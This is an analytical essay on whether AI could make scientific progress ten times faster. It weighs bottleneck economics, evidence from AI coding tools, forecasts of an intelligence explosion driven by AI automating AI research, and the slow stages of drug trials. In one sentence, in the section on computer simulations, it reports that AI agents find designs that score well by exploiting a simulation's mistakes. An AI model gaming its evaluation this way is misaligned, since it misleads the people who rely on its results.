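The results depend heavily on θ, and for its value Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They used differences between team members to estimate, in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, how the impact of a team's papers or patents depends on what its members achieve elsewhere. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. At −1, a team of two researchers whose work usually earns 10 and 90 citations should expect about 18 citations, rather than the average of 50.

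That is good evidence that weak members hold teams back, but the model is about tasks rather than people. Jones argues that the same principles apply to tasks, and they may. But when eminent scientists write papers with beginners, they have often picked modest projects for the beginners' sake, which would make bottlenecks look stronger than they are.

Jones also argues from history that bottlenecks limit the gains from machines, even those already almost infinitely better than people at some research tasks. In a talk that appears as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he says that statistical software runs in seconds a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics doesn't seem to have sped up tenfold as a result, he says, though he admits that nobody has a good measure. Computers have become about 10^17 times more productive over five decades, while the productivity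 of the whole economy has roughly tripled.

This history rules out a θ of 0 or more fairly convincingly for the fields he mentions, but it can't distinguish −1/2 from −3. Other things also changed. The economist Bronwyn Hall, whose comments Jones cites, says that computers took over key tasks in particle physics and people still do a large share of the work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people.

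The most direct evidence about AI comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had been equally active a year earlier, and measured the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. They distinguished three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone until they finish.

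With autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). The 30% increase reflects only autocomplete and supervised agents, because the autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves.

| Increase after adopting the tool | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
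|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, based on how autocomplete's gains fade from one stage to the next. This corresponds to a θ of about −3, a much stronger bottleneck than Jones uses. At that value, the maximum speed-up from automating half of human research tasks would fall from 9 to about 4, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over roughly 73% of them, even if all the equipment improved without limit.

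Demirer and colleagues call the estimate suggestive, and there are good reasons not to apply it unchanged to science. It comes from autocomplete alone and assumes that every stage is equally hard to substitute. It also comes from the first 30 weeks, when a developer has new tools but probably the same colleagues, review process and release schedule. Given a few years, a team could reorganise around faster coding, and the bottleneck would look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor think this adjustment takes decades.

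Agents tend to write wordy code, so counting lines of code probably exaggerates the gain at the start, although this wouldn't explain why the effect keeps shrinking between commits and releases. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. The researchers looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found that they made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if all of that increase came from being busy, most of the effect of the supervised agents would remain. The effect on releases is less certain, at 29% for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of the other two products in that category.

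The agents' results are more informative about autonomy than the headline figures. By the researchers' calibrated formula, a tool that only wrote code, in unlimited amounts and for free, would raise releases by about 9%, barely more than the formula gives for autocomplete's 228%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, and their effects on the middle stages were far larger than the formula predicted for a code-only tool, probably because agents also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for review. So the bottleneck moved when AI took on a wider range of tasks, much as Jones's model would suggest, whereas writing code even faster would have achieved almost nothing.

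More releases didn't lead to more use, either. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but together they attracted no more users in their first three months than new apps had before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have no attention to spare. If attention is the limit, the last bottleneck lies outside production, as it does for scientists with too many papers to read.

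In AI research, the available estimates disagree on the sign of θ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily extra thinking can replace computing power. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so θ is above zero and there is no ceiling. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution was near zero, so extra thinking would be almost useless without more computing power.

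### What the equation leaves out

Jones's speed-up is the one on the first day. It fades if ideas get harder to find, which he says is likely for economic growth and computer chips. As a rough guide, if research gets harder at the rate Bloom and his co-authors found across the American economy, a ninefold jump in research output at the start of a decade would yield about 37 years of progress by the end of it, a 36-fold jump about 61 years, and a 225-fold jump only about 95. A full century of progress would require a 290-fold jump. At θ = −1, that is possible only if the tasks AI can't improve take up less than 6% of today's research spending.

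He also holds the research budget fixed. Progress in his model is proportional to the budget, so tripling research spending would triple every number in the table above. Research takes only about 3% of the economy, so tripling it is affordable, particularly if AI has made the economy larger.

Prices work in the opposite direction. Jones takes wages and the cost of equipment as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for all of them at once. When AI does all the thinking and a third of spending goes on equipment it can't improve, every laboratory wants three times as much equipment. If manufacturers can't expand, the extra money only raises prices. Laboratories still gain from no longer waiting on human work, but not from spending more on equipment, so the ceiling falls from 9 to 3. If AI can improve half of the equipment, the ceiling falls from 36 to 6.

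The model leaves out waiting time. More money can't make a mouse age faster, though it can pay for the parallel studies that Amodei has in mind. Spending is also a poor guide to how much waiting matters, because an 18-month animal study may take up a small part of a laboratory's budget but most of its schedule.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there could be fixed lags of a few years between extra research effort and its results, and say these would delay a century of progress without preventing it. They are right, but the delay matters a lot in a forecast for a single decade. If progress ran at its usual rate for three years and at ten times that rate for the next seven, the decade would bring 73 years of progress instead of 100.

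The last simplification is that ρ and λ move independently, as if AI could become much better at its own tasks without taking on new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, links them. Each 1% improvement in the technology increases by η% the research that a given amount of computing can do, and shrinks by μ% the share of tasks only people can do. If μ is 1, technology ten times as good leaves people with a tenth of their tasks, which raises the ceiling a hundredfold at θ = −1. If μ is 0.25, people keep 56% of their tasks and the ceiling triples. A forecaster using this model needs to know how quickly better AI spreads to new kinds of work, and neither the length of task AI can do nor its score on existing tasks measures that.

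### Which number each camp disputes

MacAskill and Moorhouse differ from the economists over θ. Their equation multiplies thinking by physical inputs, which is the case θ = 0. They give thinking a weight of 70% because labour takes about 70% of American research spending, and Jones uses practically the same statistic. If thinking became unlimited and physical inputs stayed as they are, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation would give unlimited progress, while Jones's formula would give 11 times the present rate at θ = −1 and 5 times at θ = −3.

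Amodei's forecast requires a very small u. It doesn't require weak bottlenecks, and his own list of limits to intelligence suggests that he wouldn't claim them. Jones discusses powerful AI directly and concludes that it won't speed progress up tenfold if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei could reply that his virtual biologist isn't confined to a computer, because it runs robots and gives people instructions. But in the equation, ρ falls when a robot takes over the pipetting, whereas pipetting that a technician does on an AI's instructions is still a human task at a human wage.

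Among the sceptics, Agrawal and colleagues dispute ρ because they think human judgment will stay hard to replace. On Jones's numbers, that alone doesn't justify much caution. If judgment made up a tenth of human research work and AI did everything else without limit, the ceiling on the speed-up would be a factor of 225. To hold the speed-up to a doubling, the tasks AI can't improve would have to take up about 70% of research spending. So a cautious forecast has to assume either that judgment is part of most of what scientists do or that experiments are also slow. Agrawal and colleagues do expect slow experiments and trials, which is the stronger part of their case.

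Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute ρ, but mainly how soon it will fall. If an agent fails unpredictably, checking its work remains a human task, as does any approval that a regulator or cautious employer requires. In the model, an agent's ability to do longer tasks, its permission to act and its physical reach matter only to the extent that they reduce what people still have to do.

Jones still thinks AI could matter a lot. He points out that raising productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, a speed-up of about 1.4 times, would make people 50 times richer in 150 years. That speed-up doesn't require autonomous researchers. At θ = −1, AI that improved half of the machine tasks without limit and left every human task unchanged would be enough to start it.

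Autonomy matters most when AI is close to doing all of the human work, and mostly in fields where nearly all of the cost is people. In mathematics, a forecaster who decided that AI could do all of the human work instead of 90% of it would have to abandon her ceiling on the speedup. In a field that spends a third of its money on things AI can't improve, the same change would raise her ceiling from about 6 to 9, and she would learn more by finding out whether the equipment could be improved.

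## Fields where experiments run on computers: AI research and mathematics

Experiments in AI research are programs that train and test models. Many finish within hours, and the main equipment is computer chips. The work needs no animals, chemicals or patients, and it avoids most of the delays that hold back a biology laboratory. This makes AI research one of the fields most likely to speed up tenfold.

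Many fast forecasts also start with AI research because better AI can do more of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI takes on more research tasks and does them better, a company gains the equivalent of more researchers. They build better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Because improved software can be used immediately, while improved chips must first be manufactured, the loop would run fastest as a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration caused by AI improving AI software without more or better chips.

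Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, a figure they treat as accurate to within a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's AI and that none of OpenAI's computing power goes to customers.

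In the rest of science, the loop mostly affects when autonomous researchers arrive. It could produce an expert AI biologist years earlier, but the cells in its experiments would take just as long to divide.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, breaks the loop into stages in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first takes over programming, becoming an Automated Coder when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, until it becomes the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. From then on the researchers are software, so each improvement makes them better at finding the next one. The model's final stage is superintelligence.

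The group has changed how it forecasts the date of the first stage. It used to rely on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to use the multiple by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from this multiple, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. If AI lets programmers work at twice their unaided speed today and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work at three times their unaided speed in six months and five times in a year.

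The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

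Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods give these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

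| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

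The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from one company, Anthropic. The February date needs the most caution. It comes from the few model runs that matched the present situation, which the model had given a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model was wrong. If its structure is at fault, keeping only the runs that fit won't correct it.

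### Returns to research effort

AI that does all AI research could still make slower and slower progress, if improvements became harder to find faster than the workforce grew. Chan and colleagues express the balance between the two as r, the returns to research effort. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. They assume that

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β),

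where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and r is λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

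MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, would give an r of about 0.3. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires AI software to be far easier to improve than technology in general.

The evidence that it is easier comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

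Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. From that starting point, progress would be ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings, or about 1.5 years.

This result is very sensitive to r. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, r would be 1.1 and the tenfold pace would take five years to reach. Software would also have to become ten billion times better, instead of about 360 times, and AI might well reach physical limits first. The equation also breaks down at high speeds. With the central estimates, progress becomes infinite about two months after it reaches the tenfold pace, which is impossible, so the last part of the 1.5 years is the least reliable.

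The estimates of r may also be too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, and some software advances help only in large training runs, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from added computing power. Other errors lower the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, which undervalues talent if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one.

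### Chips and data

The 1.5-year calculation assumes that researchers never have to wait for chips. But testing ideas takes computing power, so a company that gained a million AI researchers and no chips could run no more tests than before. It might still choose its tests better, stop failing ones sooner, or try ideas on small models and work out what would happen on large ones. It is unclear how far this extra thinking can replace computing power.

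Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, based on the same data from four AI companies, differ on how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. The first treats an experiment as a fixed amount of computing. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two can readily replace each other. The second assumes that an experiment is informative only when its size is a certain fraction of the largest training runs. On that assumption, experiments became more expensive as those runs grew, and the companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they had no substitute. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether small experiments show what works at full scale, and Chan and colleagues say there isn't enough data to settle that.

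If experiments have to grow with the largest models, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they also reduce the computing needed for training, and companies then train larger models. Choosing better experiments does help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

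That is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, quotes a rule of thumb from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing raised to the power 0.45. By this rule, 2.3 times the computing alone would make research about 1.45 times as fast, and two more doublings of efficiency would make it about 2.7 times as fast. However, the tasks are much smaller than the decisions that go into a leading model, where a wrong choice can waste months of training.

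Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Models can still learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check them, as in mathematics. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. It is much less suited to biology, so an AI that became excellent at AI research might not become equally good at biology.

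### Hard tasks and long training runs

People at AI companies still make most major decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments but lags well behind them at choosing goals.

In one test, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is some evidence that small experiments can mislead.

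Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's choice was better than the person's. The best model's choice was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase shows that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had erred.

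Anthropic argues that AI could make research much faster even without good judgment, because setting the direction is less than 10% of the work. If it were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow up to a twentyfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive progress despite bottlenecks like this one. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

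There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. A run can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, research would advance in three months as much as it now does in two and a half years, so a model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training. If neither worked well enough, the pace would level off long before the equation for r predicts.

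### Automated work and faster progress

AI companies publish several figures that people often quote as if they measured the same thing.

| What the figure describes | Figure | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Code added at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of one task |
| Anthropic's research and development done with only high-level supervision, August 2026 | 26%, up from 1% in March | Share of all the work |
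| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided, October 2026 | 46% | Success rate on work people chose to delegate |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Volume |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times | Speed-up of people |
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Speed-up of progress |

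Only the last row measures how much faster AI itself is improving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law. Scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so if AI is the main cause, it must also be saving a lot of time on work that people still supervise closely.

A small change in the success rate can also make a large difference to the time saved. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result and does the task herself if the agent failed. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, she spends about 2.1 hours on average and works 1.4 times as fast. At 90%, she spends 0.8 hours on average and works almost four times as fast.

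Kwa uses the increase in code volume to estimate how much AI speeds up research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so if AI speeds up nothing else, producing eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The answer barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If replacement is hard, producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees time for everything else. If it is easy, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same volume.

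Wordy or barely useful code would lower the figure, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. By Greenblatt's rule, AI progress would then be only about 1.7 times as fast, because the supply of chips hasn't changed. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and some METR colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged in April that the researchers' own estimate of 4 was very unlikely to be right if it meant that AI was as useful as everyone doing everything four times as fast.

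METR's estimate of 1.9 is better evidence because it is based on benchmark results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They tracked an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that its growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have clear goals and checkable answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work.

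Outsiders also have to take METR's word for the role of AI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence from the public version. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Automation may not explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

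If AI is the main cause, it must be speeding researchers up by far more than 1.9-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup needed to double overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better software depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to speed up by the square of the software speedup, which Cotra, allowing for uncertainty about the starting figure, puts at 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required speedup might now be about 10-fold. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold.

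Cotra's argument also bears on whether researchers can replace chips. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, but the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 (a θ of −1) instead of the 1 that Cotra assumes. Then even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of software progress if the supply of experiments stayed the same. If AI has already made software progress 2.5 times as fast, bottlenecks in AI research must be weaker than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. The redactions make this hard to confirm, because Anthropic may also be running more experiments.

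### The case for limited acceleration

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written before METR's assessment, he argues that each round of self-improvement loses some of its effect.

One loss occurs because agents can optimise only narrow targets. An agent can lower a model's error on a test overnight, but that doesn't reliably make the model more useful to people. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together. He recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but the software never changed his job.

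Running more agents in parallel also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Letting AI choose the tasks doesn't fully solve this, since copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Anthropic's twentyfold ceiling assumes that a person can direct twenty times as much work equally well, and Lambert gives good reason to doubt that.

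Lambert also expects company politics to keep slowing research a little, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. He worries more that automated research will be excellent at improving existing methods but poor at finding new ones. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs arrive years apart and most progress is incremental. But if Epoch AI is right that reasoning models drove the recent acceleration, a single new method mattered a great deal, which supports Lambert's view.

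The evidence so far doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. METR compares a steady rate of improvement of about 15 points a year before October 2025 with a faster one of about 29 afterwards. A single jump could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from automating most programming. Cotra's reasoning counts somewhat against a one-off gain, because even holding the faster rate requires AI to help researchers more every month. If the rate were still about 29 points a year in late 2027, Lambert would look right and the AI Futures Project badly wrong.

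### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics comes closest to having no physical bottleneck, because finding and checking a proof takes computing power but no months-long experiments. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, as AI produced many results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and more than 60 times the average rate over those years. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is doing more than finding counterexamples.

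By this measure, mathematics has made several decades of progress in half a year. The rate can't last, because at 32 problems every six months the list would be empty in about another year. Solving famous problems is also only part of mathematics.

Checking proofs need not slow mathematics down if the proofs are formal, because a computer can verify one of any length. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is quick for a famous conjecture but slower for a new theory with its own definitions. Proofs in ordinary prose still need human readers, and AI can write them much faster than people can read them.

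Human understanding is a tighter limit, but only on some kinds of mathematics. An AI can use a verified theorem to prove another even if nobody knows why the first is true, but a person who wants to know why has to work through the argument at human speed. That probably explains why dynomight's personal gain was only about 50% while famous problems were being solved at more than 60 times the old rate.

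## Fields where experiments take place in laboratories and patients

A computer can check an AI's proof of a theorem the same day, but a drug, battery material or theory of a new particle that an AI proposes is only a guess until someone tests it physically. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this testing to become the main bottleneck as ideas become almost effortless to produce. They think fields whose results a computer can check will advance faster than the others.

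How far the other fields lag depends on their experiments. Many chemical reactions finish within hours and robots can run them in bulk, so an autonomous AI with enough robots could speed up much of chemistry. Materials scientists can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, but someone has to make and measure each promising one, and some need rare-earth elements that come from very few places. Particle physics is short of data rather than theories, so an AI would need time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which took years to build and already has many research groups competing to use it.

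Biology is the most important case because Amodei's forecast is about biology and medicine. Drug developers also keep unusually good records of how long each step takes and how often it fails.

### One drug from target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly check whether the compound is safe, usually in a few dozen people. Phase II trials look for signs that it helps patients, and Phase III trials measure the benefit in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

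For the time before human trials, the table below uses a figure from ASPE, a policy office in the US health department. The later durations come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and describe drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | What mainly sets the pace |
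|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Varies widely | Low | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Finding a compound and testing it in cells and animals | 2.6 years | Low | Laboratory work and biological waiting time |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | Patient follow-up |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | Patient follow-up |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | Patient follow-up |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | Thinking, by officials |

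Once a company has a target, these stages take about 13 years. If AI did everything before the human trials instantly, the drug would arrive after 10.5 years, only 1.25 times as fast. At the current pace, a drug AI conceived on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year 13, after Amodei's decade ended. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as better ideas.

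Recent trends in clinical development have gone the other way. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First-in-Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers nearly 11,000 drug programmes, found that a new drug's chance of getting from Phase I to approval fell from 7.9% to 6.7% in three years. Norstella, which owns Citeline, thinks this is because companies are taking on harder diseases and many are working on the same ones.

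### More candidates or better ones

The most obvious use for a million AI researchers is to run more projects in parallel. At today's failure rates, one approval takes about 15 drugs entering Phase I, seven entering Phase II and two entering Phase III. To get ten times as many approvals this way, companies would need ten times as many trials in each phase and about ten times as many patients. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials already stop early or run late because they can't recruit enough volunteers. AI could make this worse by designing treatments for smaller and smaller groups of patients.

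Parallel projects also can't use one another's results until those results exist. A drug takes about 8.5 years to get from the chemist's first attempts to the end of Phase II, which is usually when a company learns that it chose the wrong target. Two attempts in sequence take 17 years. A hundred attempts at once take 8.5 years, but none can draw on the results of the others. Starting more projects therefore helps if one of today's ideas is right, but helps much less if finding the right idea depends on knowing why the first hundred failed.

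If AI instead chose candidates so well that no drug ever failed, each approval would take one drug in each phase, rather than 15 in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. The largest reductions would be in the early phases, but Phase III trials usually need far more patients. If the supply of Phase III patients is the limit, perfect selection would only double the number of approvals, and a tenfold rise would still need five times as many Phase III trials.

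Better drugs could make those trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Five times as many trials at a quarter of the size would take 1.25 times as many patients as today. This is the best case for a tenfold rise in new medicines, and it assumes that AI never backs a drug that fails and doubles the average drug's effect.

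Safety testing sets a minimum size for a trial. If no participant has a particular side effect, researchers need about 3,000 participants to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. A more capable drug designer might make the side effect less likely, but would need just as many participants to show that it was this rare.

### How well a test predicts the patient

An AI can choose better drug candidates only if some test separates the good ones from the bad. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the quality of these tests matters much more than the number of compounds a company tests.

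During the 1980s and 1990s, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times as fast since the 1970s. Yet the cost of each new drug, after inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell calls this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

In their model, every candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. A company tests many candidates and takes forward the highest scorers. Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients, and that scores and true values are both normally distributed. We can then calculate the chance that a candidate would work if its score only just puts it in the top one in 10,000, or in the top one in some larger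 number.

| Predictive validity | Top one in 10,000 | Top one in 100,000 | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 41% | 52% |

Improving the test from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the chance of success from 18% to 30%. That helps more than testing ten times as many candidates, and almost as much as testing a hundred times as many. With a poor test, increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold makes almost no difference. Scannell and Bosley found a similar pattern across much of the range they modelled, and say that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a change of 0.1 as noise.

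Scannell and Bosley suspect that predictive validity has fallen over time. In their hypothesis, a good test for a disease leads to good drugs, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease. Research moves to diseases with poor tests, which scientists keep using because they have nothing better. The hypothesis is difficult to check because companies rarely know how predictive their tests are. It fits the rise in approvals after about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases.

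A million AI researchers using today's tests would move companies to the right in this table, where the gains are small if the test is poor. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (Decoding Bio), Scannell argues that training AI on data from poor biological models mostly produces wrong answers faster. An AI that invented a better test for a disease would move companies down the table and benefit every later drug for that disease. So AI that can invent new tests is worth more to drug development than AI that proposes compounds.

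### Replacing the experiment

Human tissue grown in the laboratory might provide better drug tests. *Human organoids* describes how tiny versions of organs, grown from stem cells, could help companies judge a drug before giving it to people. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, about 75% of the cost of drug development goes on drugs that fail, so even modestly better tests would be valuable.

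Researchers can sometimes validate a new test without waiting for new trials, by checking whether it would have picked out the effective drugs among those already tried in patients. They could do this in months, but only for diseases that have some effective drugs. The diseases that most need better tests are those where nearly every drug has failed, and there researchers can't tell a test that rejects bad drugs from one that rejects everything.

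Computer simulations are quicker still, but Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them to filter candidates for experiments, not to replace the experiments. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding designs that score well by exploiting a simulation's mistakes. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of BindCraft, a protein design program. The team behind it screened its candidates with AlphaFold 3 and found that a substantial share of those predicted to work were false positives.

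An AI could also look for answers in the millions of health records that hospitals already hold. Those records show which treatments and outcomes occur together, but they may not show whether the treatment caused the outcome, because doctors may give stronger drugs to sicker patients. The AI could use the records to suggest what to test, but someone would still have to run the trial.

### What automated laboratories have done

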